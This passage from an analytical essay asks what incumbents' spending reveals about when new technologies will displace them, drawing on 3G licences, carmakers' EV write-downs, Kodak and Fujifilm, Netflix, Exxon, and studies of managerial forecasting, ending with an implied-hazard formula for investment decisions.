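Telefónica's conduct was less consistent than its €4.8 billion write-off suggests. It withdrew from the British auction in April 2000 because, as it told RCR Wireless (2000), an investment at those prices would be difficult to make profitable. In August its partnership with Sonera won a licence in Germany, where bidders paid nearly as much per resident. An outsider judging Telefónica's view of 3G by its spending would have reached opposite conclusions in April and August.

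### Carmakers go electric, and partly come back

Around 2020, critics often cited carmakers as incumbents that were moving too slowly. But in 2021 General Motors (GM) said it would spend $35 billion on electric and self-driving vehicles by 2025, and it hoped to stop selling petrol cars by 2035. Ford planned to spend more than $30 billion by 2025 and expected 40 percent of its worldwide sales to be fully electric by 2030. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Fiat and Chrysler, planned to put more than €30 billion into electrification and software by 2025. From these plans, an outsider would have inferred that the industry expected electric cars to take about 40 percent of the market by 2030.

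In December 2025 Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges. It stopped making its electric F-150 Lightning pickup and, according to Fortune (2025), decided to build conventional trucks at an electric-vehicle factory in Tennessee. The charges exceeded the company's operating income for the previous three years (Denning, 2025, *Will Ford's Massive EV Charge Be Another Dead End?*). GM's charges had reached $7.6 billion by January 2026 (Bloomberg, 2026, *GM's EV Charges Balloon to $7.6 Billion as US Demand Craters*). In February Stellantis revealed charges of €22.2 billion, which its chief executive called the "cost of over-estimating the pace of the energy transition" (Claims Journal, 2026). By then, charges at carmakers worldwide totaled about $55 billion.

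Most of that money went on impaired assets, cancelled projects, supplier compensation and reorganisation (Huxiu, *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争*, 2026), not on losses from selling electric cars.

The size of the error in years isn't settled, because 2030 hasn't arrived. In the United States, electric cars made up 7.8 percent of new registrations in 2025, slightly down from 8.0 percent, according to figures that Fallah cites. To reach 40 percent by 2030 the share would have to grow by 39 percent every year. If it grew by 20 percent a year, it would get there in about 2034, and at 10 percent a year in about 2042. So for the American market an inference from the 2021 promises looks at least four years too early, and it could easily be out by more than ten. (Ford's target was for worldwide sales, which makes the comparison rough.)

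Some of this may reflect a change in American policy rather than a mistake about technology. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers ended on 30 September 2025. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA), Ford (F), and GM (GM) Face a Weaker EV Market* reports that a Reuters investigation a year later blamed Trump administration policies, chiefly the end of the credit, for derailing American electric-vehicle projects. GM delivered about 25,500 electric cars in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, down 62 percent from 66,501 a year earlier, according to *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories* (Williams, 2026). That drop exaggerates the lasting effect because buyers had rushed to use the credit in its final weeks, which raised the 2025 figure.

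Policy explains only part of the misjudgment. The electric share of American registrations didn't grow in 2025, even though buyers could claim the credit for nine months. The early plans also depended on buyers paying extra for an electric car and on costs falling quickly as production grew. But large electric pickups need expensive batteries, and too few people wanted the trucks at that price. Because of these mistakes about costs and demand, Ford would probably have had to write off some of its investment under any president.

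In China, Toyota, Nissan and Honda made the opposite mistake. They lost sales there in 2026 because they had moved to electric cars too slowly, according to International Business Times' *Toyota, Nissan and Honda Suffer Steep China Sales Declines* (2026). Electric cars were displacing incumbents in China while incumbents in another large market were writing off electric-car factories. A forecast of when electric cars would win would have been nearly useless to either group unless it specified a country.

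A company may also take a write-down while still believing in the technology. Ford's American electric sales fell by about 60 percent in the first half of 2026, but Huxiu reports that the company was still converting a Kentucky factory to build an electric pickup with a base price of $28,350, with deliveries from autumn 2027. An outsider who looked only at the $19.5 billion write-down would have missed that Ford was giving up on expensive electric trucks but still investing in cheap ones.

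Subsidies make this kind of spending especially hard to interpret. Suppose Ford's managers in 2021 saw an 80 percent chance that good, cheap electric cars would exist by 2030, and a 60 percent chance that governments would keep supporting them. If the factories needed both, and the two were independent, the managers gave their plan a 48 percent chance of success. Managers with the two probabilities reversed would have reached the same 48 percent and built the same factories, so an outsider could not have told from the spending which group was more confident in the technology.

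### Why the dates were wrong

Extrapolation misled companies in booms and slumps alike. GE's managers expected growth to continue during the good years, then expected the slump to continue. The telephone industry did something similar. After the auctions, BT's former head of technology said that 3G phones might never appear, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A write-down is therefore a new forecast rather than a reliable correction of the old one, because managers who have just had a bad year may be too pessimistic.

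Rivalry and shared assumptions also led the incumbents to make the same mistake at the same time. When the carmakers made their promises in 2021, they were watching the same competitors, and many were relying on the same subsidies and emissions rules. When American policy changed, it hurt all of them at once. An outsider who counted each promise as independent evidence would have been far too confident, as with the nine firms that copied the tenth.

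The firms that spend the most also tend to have the most extreme forecasts, which would be a problem even if firms never copied each other and were right on average. Suppose five telephone companies expect mobile data to become profitable in 2004, 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012, and the true answer is 2008. The two most optimistic companies bid highest and win the only two licences. An outsider who looks at the winners infers a date of 2005, three years too early, even though the average of all five forecasts is right. Economists call the winner's tendency to overpay for this reason the winner's curse.

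The same problem may have affected GE's purchase, since Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made a rival offer for parts of Alstom in 2014 and lost. The remedy is to count the companies that considered an investment and declined, as Telefónica did in London in April 2000. But companies rarely announce decisions not to spend, so this evidence is much harder to find than the price of a licence or a factory.

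## When did incumbents judge the threat correctly?

Kodak's managers knew decades ahead that digital cameras would probably replace film. The company invested heavily in digital photography but still went bankrupt in 2012. Its rival Fujifilm badly underestimated how fast film sales would fall, yet it survived. So an outsider who sees that a firm forecast the threat correctly, invested visibly or survived can't assume it also did the other two.

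### What Kodak's managers expected

In August 1981 Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored still pictures on a floppy disk. One of Kodak's largest retail photofinishers asked Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether it should be worried. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), Barabba then ran a large study of both technologies and how quickly people were likely to adopt the new one. He concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

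Kodak turned out to have nearly twenty years before demand for film began to fall. World demand peaked in 2000, according to The Shashi's *Fujifilm Holdings*, and digital cameras didn't outsell film cameras until 2002. Barabba was right if he meant that Kodak had at least ten years, but nine years early if he meant that film would start to decline in about 1991.

Two older forecasts came closer to the actual date. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) reports that in 1978 Kodak's forecasters expected digital technology to replace film in the 2000s. Larry Matteson, a former Kodak executive, remembered writing a report in 1979 that predicted government reconnaissance would switch to digital first, then professional photographers and finally the mass market, all by 2010. According to an *Economist* article reproduced in *Dead Media Beat*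 (2012), he was only a few years off.

Barabba's and Matteson's stories call for some caution because they are recollections. People at a company with 145,000 employees must have written many forecasts, and former managers are more likely to remember the ones that came true. The 1978 forecast has better support because Vinokurova and Kapoor used archives as well as interviews, but they left it out of the main text of their published article.

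Kodak's managers also got worse at predicting when the change would come as it drew closer. George Fisher, who joined from Motorola as chief executive in 1993, expected the digital business to start breaking even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said later. Like the telephone companies that bought 3G licences, he was right about the technology but expected customers to adopt it sooner than they did.

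### What an outsider would have concluded from the spending

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) calculate in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* that Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development between 1966 and 2006, more than 5 percent of its revenue. Kodak built the first megapixel image sensor in 1986 and began selling a professional digital camera in 1991 for $20,000 or more. In 2004 and 2005, it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

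Kodak's total research spending was almost no evidence of whether its managers saw the threat from digital photography or whether the company would survive it, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 for both questions. Kodak had spent 5 or 6 percent of its sales on research since long before digital cameras mattered, so the figure didn't jump when managers saw the threat. Fujifilm spent a similar share, so the figure couldn't have shown that Kodak would fail and Fujifilm would survive.

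The division of the budget would have been much more useful. A later draft of the same study, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2023), says that Kodak gave a third of its research budget to digital technologies from the early 1980s. The published article doesn't repeat the figure in its main text. *Learning by revisiting assumptions* (Barabba, 2018) seems to disagree, since it refers to Kodak's decision not to focus its investments on digital technology in the 1980s. Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend a third of its research budget on a technology without committing to sell products that use it.

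There is some evidence that the replacement effect held Kodak back at that later stage. When asked in the late 1970s whether work on the first digital prototype should continue, the head of the division that made Kodak's cameras replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." An engineer who worked on digital products there until 1997 later complained that the company wanted digital to grow only where it wouldn't take sales from film.

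The outsider would have drawn the opposite conclusion from Kodak's spending on film. In 1991 Kodak began developing a new film format, the Advanced Photo System, with Fujifilm and three camera makers. The partners spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and expected to sell eight million cameras in 1997, but sold fewer than half that. In 1998 Kodak agreed to put more than $1 billion into film manufacturing in China. It hoped the new Chinese middle class would buy lots of film, but many went straight to digital cameras, as the *Economist* noted.

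Kodak's managers expected digital cameras to become competitive, but not immediately, and they developed the new format partly to make use of the years in between. An outsider could easily have taken it as a sign that they expected film to last. Managers may therefore invest in an old product even when they believe it is doomed, as long as they think they can earn the money back in time. The Chinese factories are harder to explain this way, because recovering that investment required many more years of film sales.

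### Why the forecast didn't save Kodak

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that senior managers understood the threat but had no comparably profitable business to move into. Colour film was so hard to make that only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. Making it involved coating a sheet of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, as it moved at 300 feet per minute. But a good engineer could build a digital camera from parts that anyone could buy, so hundreds of companies entered the market and prices fell.

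In 2000 Kodak's photography division earned $1.4 billion on sales of $10.2 billion, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018). If digital cameras earned a margin of 3 percent, Kodak would have needed roughly $47 billion of camera sales to replace that profit. One industry report from the late 1990s forecast that the world market for digital cameras would reach $10 billion by 2000. Even if Kodak had known exactly when film would decline and had won every customer in a market that size, it would have replaced only about a fifth of the profit.

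The film business was also difficult to shrink. The factories had high fixed costs, so the cost of each roll rose as sales fell. Because film expires, Kodak couldn't make several years' supply at once and store it. Shih remembers a type of film that sold less than a single production batch in a year. Cinema film kept the factories busy until cinemas went digital too.

Kodak foresaw that digital cameras would displace film, and its own digital cameras broke even in 2003, just before smartphones started to replace them. In 2011, Kodak's last full year before bankruptcy, film earned $34 million and digital cameras lost $349 million.

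Shih has a reason to blame the industry's structure, because he ran the business that struggled. Vinokurova and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a much wider set of documents, but they also interviewed Shih. The engineer's complaint also suggests that Kodak could have done better in the 1990s. Still, almost nobody made lasting profits from cheap digital cameras, so it is hard to see how a bolder Kodak could have earned anything close to its old income from them.

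A better escape was probably to leave photography, and Kodak tried that early. In 1988 it bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, partly because it had 500,000 chemical compounds from its film research that might have medical uses. It also had a large copier business. But the drug business needed far more research money, the copiers barely made a profit, and Kodak had borrowed heavily to buy Sterling. Fisher said that only film was generating significant cash and that it couldn't support everything else. Between 1994 and 1996 Kodak sold both businesses and concentrated on photography. (It got about $6.2 billion for Sterling's parts, roughly what it had paid after inflation.)

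### Fujifilm's forecast was worse

Fujifilm also depended on film. In 2000, photographic products made up 60 percent of its sales and two-thirds of its profit, according to Digital Imaging Reporter. Its new president, Shigetaka Komori, planned for colour film demand to fall by 10 percent a year. By January 2006, demand was falling by more than 20 percent a year, he admitted in The Japan Times' *Fuji Photo plans to ax 5,000 jobs, reduce its film lineup* (2006).

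If we count film as displaced once its sales have halved, Komori expected the company to have about twice as long as it did. Film demand takes 6.6 years to halve if it falls 10 percent a year, and 3.1 years if it falls 20 percent.

He responded with deep cuts. Fujifilm said it would spend 165 billion yen, about $1.4 billion, by March 2007 to restructure the film business. It would cut 5,000 jobs, a third of the division, and close several production lines. In the quarter to June 2006, the restructuring cost 27.4 billion yen and net profit fell 70 percent, according to AFP's *Fuji Photo's profits hit by restructuring costs* (2006).

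At the same time, Fujifilm was building a $400 million research centre where, according to GLOBIS, scientists looked for other uses for the company's knowledge of film. Film contains collagen and has to be protected from oxidation, and both collagen and oxidation matter in skin care. Fujifilm launched a cosmetics brand in 2007 and bought the drug company Toyama Chemical in 2008, according to The Shashi's *Repurposing photographic technology into cosmetics*. It also used its experience of coating thin films to make materials for liquid-crystal screens. It reported a record profit for the year to March 2015.

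Fujifilm survived its managers' bad forecast partly because it had other sources of income when film collapsed. It had taken control of Fuji Xerox, a copier maker, in 2001, five years after Kodak sold its own copier business. It bought Toyama Chemical 14 years after Kodak sold Sterling. Kodak had seen the need to diversify much sooner, but it couldn't afford to keep funding the new businesses until film declined.

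Fujifilm's cuts would have been a clear signal to an outsider, but a late one. By the time it announced them, film demand had been falling for about five years, Nikon had just said it would phase out most of its film cameras, and Konica Minolta was leaving photography. Fujifilm's new businesses were harder to spot. In March 2006 it announced that it would spend nearly $8.5 million on a move into pharmaceuticals, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Camera Makers Are Still in Throes of Digital Shift*. That was less than 1 percent of what it was spending to shrink the film business, so most observers could reasonably have ignored it.

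### Netflix replaced its own product

Netflix became known for mailing DVDs to subscribers. In January 2007, while that business was still growing, it began streaming them a small selection of films at no extra charge. It planned to spend about $40 million on streaming that year, roughly 4 percent of its 2006 revenue.

The replacement effect was unusually weak for Netflix. Its customers paid a monthly fee, so the company lost no revenue when someone watched a movie online instead of ordering a disc, and it saved the postage. Kodak, by contrast, lost film sales when people used digital cameras.

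The change hurt Netflix in 2011, when it began charging separately for DVDs and streaming. The price of having both rose by 60 percent, from $9.99 to $15.98 a month. Netflix lost 800,000 American subscribers in one quarter, and its share price fell by more than 75 percent in under five months. DVDs were still much more profitable than streaming. Netflix kept about half of its DVD revenue after direct costs, compared with about a tenth of its American streaming revenue.

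Netflix's American DVD revenue fell from $1.14 billion in 2012 to $542 million in 2016, and the company mailed its last disc in September 2023. Anyone who took the 2007 launch of its streaming service as a forecast that DVDs were about to disappear would have been years too early. At $40 million, the service was cheap enough to be worth trying even if streaming had taken another decade to catch on. The 2011 price change was stronger evidence, because Netflix was risking its most profitable customers. But by then Netflix was also influencing how soon DVDs would decline, because its streaming service and prices were driving people away from them.

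### Exxon's private forecasts and public statements

Managers sometimes publicly contradict their own experts' forecasts. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the internal global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, and the average projection was about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Yet in 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier.

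Exxon's scientists were forecasting the temperature of the atmosphere, and they could use the same physics as everyone else. That temperature doesn't depend on what a competitor charges or whether customers like a product. Their success therefore gives little reason to think that Exxon could predict when electric cars would reduce its petrol sales. The case does show that an outsider who relied on the chief executive's speeches would have misjudged what the company knew.

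Shih says Kodak's managers avoided discussing film's decline in public because they feared speeding it up. A shop that expects film to disappear has less reason to give it shelf space, so fewer people buy it. Critics took the managers' silence as a sign that they didn't see the decline coming.

### What people could see at the time

Outsiders could see Kodak's digital patents and cameras, and they drew conclusions from its behaviour. In 1984 the securities analyst Ty Govatos warned that if Kodak made a large acquisition, many investors would take it as confirmation that its existing businesses were no longer attractive. Kodak bought Sterling in 1988. In 1993 a *Forbes* writer saw Kodak's Photo CD, which stored pictures taken on film on a compact disc, as a sure sign that computers would someday absorb photography. Both were roughly right about the direction of change, but they could not have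 worked out from the purchase or the disc when film sales would fall.

Kodak's digital losses were less visible because it reported most of them in a larger segment called Information, which also included copiers. Govatos estimated them at $200 million to $400 million a year and complained that most analysts refused to believe him. An accurate figure would have helped, because a company that keeps losing that much must think the new technology is important, even if it is wrong about the timing.

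The internal forecasts of 1978, 1979 and 1981 became widely known only when former managers described them or researchers examined the company's papers. Exxon's projections also came from internal documents and scientific papers, many of which the public first saw decades later.

Kodak's annual reports also left out what may be the best evidence of its managers' beliefs, which is that Fisher and his finance chief tried to find a buyer for the whole company in the mid-1990s. They held merger talks with Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but no deal followed. Vinokurova and Kapoor learned about the search from participants more than twenty years later. Yet in 1994, as Vinokurova and Kapoor show, Kodak had told the public that it expected its older products to bring in most of its profit for many years, and in 1996 investors valued the company at more than $26 billion.

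## How well does corporate investment predict the future in general?

Relying on famous failures can make incumbents seem to misjudge threats far more often than they do. Suppose 100 incumbents face a new technology and 30 misjudge it. Journalists and business professors write about 15 of those 30, because failures make good stories, but only 5 of the other 70. The incumbent was wrong in 75 percent of these 20 accounts, while the true rate is 30 percent.

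Starting from technologies that succeeded causes a different problem, because it leaves out every incumbent that rightly ignored a new technology. King and Baatartogtokh (2015) give an example in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. The Harvard professors Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower warned disk drive makers that they were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as their predecessors had ignored earlier, smaller formats. When Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had described. The 2.5- and 3.5-inch drives went on to dominate the industry, and nobody makes the 1.8-inch drive any more. An outsider who relied on the incumbents' lack of spending would have made a better forecast than Christensen and Bower did.

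### Incumbents often introduce the new technology

In 1996 the *Business Times* pointed out that leadership of the typewriter industry had passed from Remington to Underwood to IBM to Wang to Microsoft, and that no leader had pioneered the next stage. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) quoted this as typical of the evidence for the belief that incumbents rarely introduce radical innovations. Most of that evidence came from case studies of single products, so Chandy and Tellis collected a broader sample.

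Chandy and Tellis began with 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They used histories and old periodicals to identify 93 important innovations introduced since 1850, and found reliable information about 64. Three experts rated how different each innovation's technology was and how much more it offered customers. Fifty-three innovations were radical by these ratings. Chandy and Tellis counted a firm as an incumbent if it was making or selling the previous generation of the product when it launched the new one.

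Incumbents introduced 47 percent of the radical innovations. Their share was 27 percent before the Second World War and 74 percent after it, though the post-war figure is only about 17 of 23 innovations. Companies with more than 2,500 employees introduced 42 percent of the innovations, even though they never made up more than 0.25 percent of American manufacturers.

Although 74 percent of the innovations came from incumbents, the share of incumbents that innovated could be far lower. If an industry has ten incumbents and one of them launches the new product, that counts as a success for incumbents in the study even if the other nine disappear. In watches, the incumbents Hattori-Seiko and Hamilton introduced the first analogue and digital quartz models, while a leading Swiss maker of mechanical watches adopted quartz so late that its position had already weakened. The sample also leaves out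 radical products that failed and whatever incumbents spent on them.

Still, if incumbents often launch new technologies, an outsider shouldn't treat a launch as a sign of unusual alarm. A launch is also a poor guide to when the old product will lose its customers. Chandy and Tellis cite research by Golder and Tellis, who found that sales of new products took off an average of 5.8 years after introduction for those introduced after the war, and 17.7 years for those introduced before it. An outsider who took the launch of a typical post-war product as a sign that the old one was about to lose its customers would have been about six years early.

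Some incumbents also back both technologies at once. Hattori-Seiko had two divisions with separate research and factories compete to develop the quartz watch. This weakens the replacement effect, as splitting the disk-drive incumbents in two did in Igami's study. An outsider who sees one division buying AI software and another building call centres may therefore be seeing two opposing forecasts from the same company.

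Fear of obsolescence does seem to make dominant firms invest more in the new technology, as the theory of the replacement effect predicts. In *What Will the Future Bring?*, Chandy, Prabhu and Antia (2002) studied how managers' expectations about a technology affect radical innovation at such firms. They concluded that anyone trying to move a dominant firm towards a new technology should warn that it will make the firm's current product obsolete, rather than promise that it will enhance that product. They advised smaller rivals not to say this publicly, because it might provoke the dominant firm into competing. More recent research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed.

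### Most of Christensen's examples didn't fit his theory

Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* gave the best-known explanation of why good companies fail. In his account, incumbents keep improving a product for their best customers until it is better than most people need. A rival then sells something cheaper and worse to customers the incumbents don't much want, and improves it until it takes over the main market. The incumbents could have responded but don't. If this happened reliably, an incumbent's heavy spending on its best customers would be a useful warning that it will be displaced.

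King and Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used in two books. They questioned 79 experts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. The education blog e-Literate reports that 58 percent of these experts were academics. To avoid influencing the answers, they didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists how many cases had each of the four elements the two researchers looked for.

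| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 | Local butchers had used the same tools for decades before large meatpackers replaced them |
| The product became better than customers needed | 17 | Computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand cost too much |
| Incumbents could have responded but didn't | 47 | Postal services had little control over their prices or labour practices when email arrived |
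| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | Department stores survived alongside catalogue sales |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, between four and five cases would be expected to have all four by chance. Seven is therefore little evidence that the elements tend to occur together, as they should if the theory explains why incumbents fail.

The test used 79 experts for 77 cases, so many of the verdicts probably depend on one person's opinion. King and Baatartogtokh argue that a few random errors wouldn't change their main findings, but a case has to pass four judgements, so errors accumulate. If each judgement were right 90 percent of the time, a case that truly had all four elements would pass only 66 percent of the time. Correcting for that would raise the count from seven to about eleven, still a small minority of the 77.

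Christensen had already answered earlier critics by arguing that statistical tests used measures too crude for his theory, and that detailed case studies supported it. King and Baatartogtokh designed their study partly in response. Digitopoly objected that they had read the theory very literally. In the *Harvard Business Review* that December, Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald argued that people often misapplied the idea, and that disruption can take so long that incumbents overlook it. That may be true, but an incumbent's survival can never count against a prediction with no time limit, so such a prediction can't help anyone decide whether to build a call centre.

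Incumbents floundered in 62 percent of the cases, which is the most useful number in the table for forecasting displacement. Christensen and Raynor picked these cases to illustrate disruption, so the rate would presumably be lower in a more representative sample. An outsider who knows only that an incumbent faces a promising new technology should therefore start with a probability of eventual displacement below 62 percent.

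Several of the experts also thought better of managers than Christensen did. One, who directs a research programme on strategy and innovation, said that firms able to compete in the new technology tended to adopt it, while weaker firms tended to make what they could from the declining market. If he is right, an outsider who sees a firm harvesting learns as much about the firm's abilities as about when its managers expect the market to disappear.

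### Managers' plans are better than their forecasts

To judge managers' forecasts directly, researchers have to ask them what they expect and then see what happens. Duke University has surveyed the finance chiefs of American companies every quarter since 1996. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) uses the answers to compare what finance chiefs expected, what they planned to spend and what happened. Its main sample covers 1998 to 2012.

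The plans predicted spending well. Across the economy, planned growth in investment over the next 12 months had a correlation of 0.78 with actual growth, where 1 would be a perfect match. When finance chiefs expected earnings to grow by one percentage point more, investment grew by about 0.6 points more over the following year. This held even after Gennaioli and colleagues allowed for share prices, borrowing conditions and uncertainty, so managers' beliefs affect what their companies spend.

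However, it is much harder to infer managers' beliefs from a single firm's spending. Earnings expectations alone explained 38 percent of the variation in investment growth for the whole economy, but only about 4 percent of the variation over time within individual firms. The survey asked only about the next year's earnings, so beliefs about later years might explain more. A single firm might also spend less because it lost a client or finished a large project, and such events mostly cancel out in a national total. An outsider would therefore learn more from 50 call-centre companies than from one, although averaging can't remove a mistake that all 50 share.

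Finance chiefs did share mistakes, expecting too much earnings growth after a year of high profits and too little after a bad year. When past profits were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, their forecasts were too high by an extra 0.6 standard deviations. They could have corrected for this by looking at their own recent accounts. So GE's managers, who expected first a boom and then a slump to continue, were making a common error.

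The survey also suggests how much managers know that outsiders don't. Finance chiefs' and stock-market analysts' forecasts of earnings growth had a correlation of 0.65 overall and about 0.4 for individual firms. Much of what managers believe is therefore probably available to anyone who reads analysts' reports. But finance chiefs' expectations were about twice as strongly linked to planned investment as analysts' expectations were, so a firm's spending still reflects something that isn't in analysts' forecasts.

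### Finance chiefs are too sure of their forecasts

Managers can also go wrong by being too certain of their forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), used 40 rounds of the Duke survey, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each round asked finance executives, most of them finance chiefs, to predict the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies over the next year. They also had to give a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

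If the executives had judged their uncertainty correctly, the return would have landed between the two figures 80 percent of the time. It did so in only 36.3 percent of 13,346 forecasts. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80 percent of past returns would have been 42.2 points wide. The executives were most overconfident when markets were most uncertain.

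Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects, though managers surely know more about their own customers than about the stock market, which nobody can predict well. Firms whose executives gave narrow ranges also seemed to invest and borrow more. Investment rose in the years after an overconfident finance chief took office, although Ben-David and colleagues couldn't show that the overconfidence caused it. Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the executives they contacted replied, so the results may not represent all executives. A study of 50 years of Japanese surveys found similar overconfidence among chief executives.

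Suppose the call-centre managers are 80 percent sure that displacement will come between 2030 and 2034. If their ranges are too narrow by the same proportion as the stock-market ranges, a range that justified 80 percent confidence would be nearly three times as wide, or roughly 2026 to 2038. This comparison is rough, because managers may be better or worse at judging customers than share prices. Still, a 12-year range has very different implications for a decision about a ten-year building than a four-year range.

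Overconfident managers also undervalue waiting, because they think they have little left to learn. They may therefore build at once. An outsider may then conclude that they have good information about their customers, when they have only underestimated how much could change.

Experience improves executives' forecasts a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts and found that their predictions of the stock market were right on average but their ranges were far too narrow. The finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, but not by enough. Most call-centre managers will have less chance to learn this way, because they will see their main product displaced at most once, while a finance chief can check a stock-market forecast against the result every year.

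### Shipowners forget that other people are ordering ships

A company can forecast demand correctly and still waste its money if its rivals respond to the same forecast. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied owners of dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and grain. When ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and returns afterwards were low.

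Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which shipowners make two mistakes. They expect a rise in demand to last longer than it will, and they partly ignore how many ships their competitors will order in response. Suppose five companies correctly estimate that the market needs 20 more ships. Each expects the other four to order 12 in total, so it orders the remaining 8. Together they order 40, twice as many as the market needs.

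This could easily happen with AI services for banks. If ten call-centre companies each correctly predict that banks will want AI, and each builds enough capacity to serve a third of the market, most of them will lose money. Their spending would be a roughly accurate guide to demand but a very misleading guide to their profits.

The same thing may happen across the economy. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found in *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* that when analysts were optimistic about the long-term earnings of S&P 500 companies, business investment boomed. Earnings growth then disappointed, and the economy weakened within one to two years. Heavy investment is therefore good evidence that people are optimistic, but it may also be a sign that they are too optimistic. When an incumbent is still expanding its old product after several good years, outsiders should probably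 expect displacement somewhat sooner than the managers' spending implies.

### Did investors see computers coming in 1973?

Investors can act on a forecast faster than managers because they can sell shares in seconds. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) argued in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that investors foresaw one of the largest displacements of the twentieth century more than a decade ahead.

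American share prices fell by nearly half between January 1973 and late 1974, and the stock market's total value stayed low relative to the economy for about ten years. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that this happened because investors had realised by the early 1970s that information technology would favour new companies and that incumbents would resist it, so they marked down the incumbents' shares. The companies that would benefit couldn't push the market back up, because most of them weren't listed yet or didn't exist. Apple went public in 1980 and Microsoft in 1986.

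The obvious rival explanation is the price of oil, which roughly quadrupled within months after Arab producers began an embargo in October 1973. Sami Alpanda and Adrian Peralta-Alva later argued that expensive energy made much of the existing machinery obsolete, which reduced the value of the companies that owned it. Hobijn and Jovanovic had addressed the oil explanation in their own paper by comparing industries. They reported that the heaviest users of energy hadn't lost the most value, while industries that later invested heavily in computers had done worse.

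The timing is inconclusive. Share prices started to fall nine months before the embargo, so the embargo can't explain the early decline, but most of the fall came after it began. High inflation and a deep recession were also hurting companies. A fall of this size would have been quite likely even if investors hadn't considered computers at all, so on its own it is weak evidence that they were reacting to computers, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The comparison between industries is better evidence, but it covers only a few industries in a single crash.

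A share price also combines several beliefs that an outsider can't separate. If a company earns a steady profit of π a year until it is displaced, investors discount future profits at a rate r, and the displacement hazard is h, its value is

π / (r + h)

Suppose the company earns $10 million a year and r is 7 percent. With no risk of displacement, it is worth $143 million. If investors come to expect a displacement hazard of 7 percent a year, its value halves to $71 million, and the median time to displacement is about ten years. But its value would also halve if investors expected oil prices to cut its profits to $5 million a year permanently, or if they began to discount profits at 14 percent. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need other evidence, such as whether the company had started to mention new competitors in its filings.

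## How can a displacement date be calculated from a spending decision?

Investors who value a company at π / (r + h) assume that it would earn the same profit forever if nobody displaced it. A building is easier to analyse, because it wears out after a known time and its owner knows what it cost. An outsider who can also estimate what the building will earn can calculate the highest displacement hazard at which the building is worth constructing.

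### The highest hazard at which a building pays

Suppose a call centre costs I, earns C a year and lasts T years. The company discounts future money at a rate r and faces a constant displacement hazard h. It collects the earnings of year t only if displacement hasn't happened by then, which has a probability of e^(−ht). Money that far away is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r+h)t), and adding up the earnings over the building's life gives its value:

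C(1 − e^(−(r+h)T)) / (r + h)

The hazard therefore works like extra interest. *Credit risk modeling with affine processes* (Duffie, 2005) derives the same rule for bonds whose issuer may default.

The implied hazard is the value of h at which the building is worth exactly I. There is no simple formula for h, but it can be found by trial and error in a spreadsheet. Suppose a call centre costs $100 million and earns $25 million a year for ten years, with r at 8 percent. It breaks even when r + h is 22.3 percent, so the implied hazard is about 14 percent a year. At that hazard, the median time to displacement is about 4.8 years.

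The building is worth its cost whether the hazard is 14 percent, 3 percent or zero, so managers who approve it may believe any of these. The calculation therefore gives only an upper bound on the hazard they believe in. An outsider can conclude that they see at least an even chance of displacement taking 4.8 years or more.

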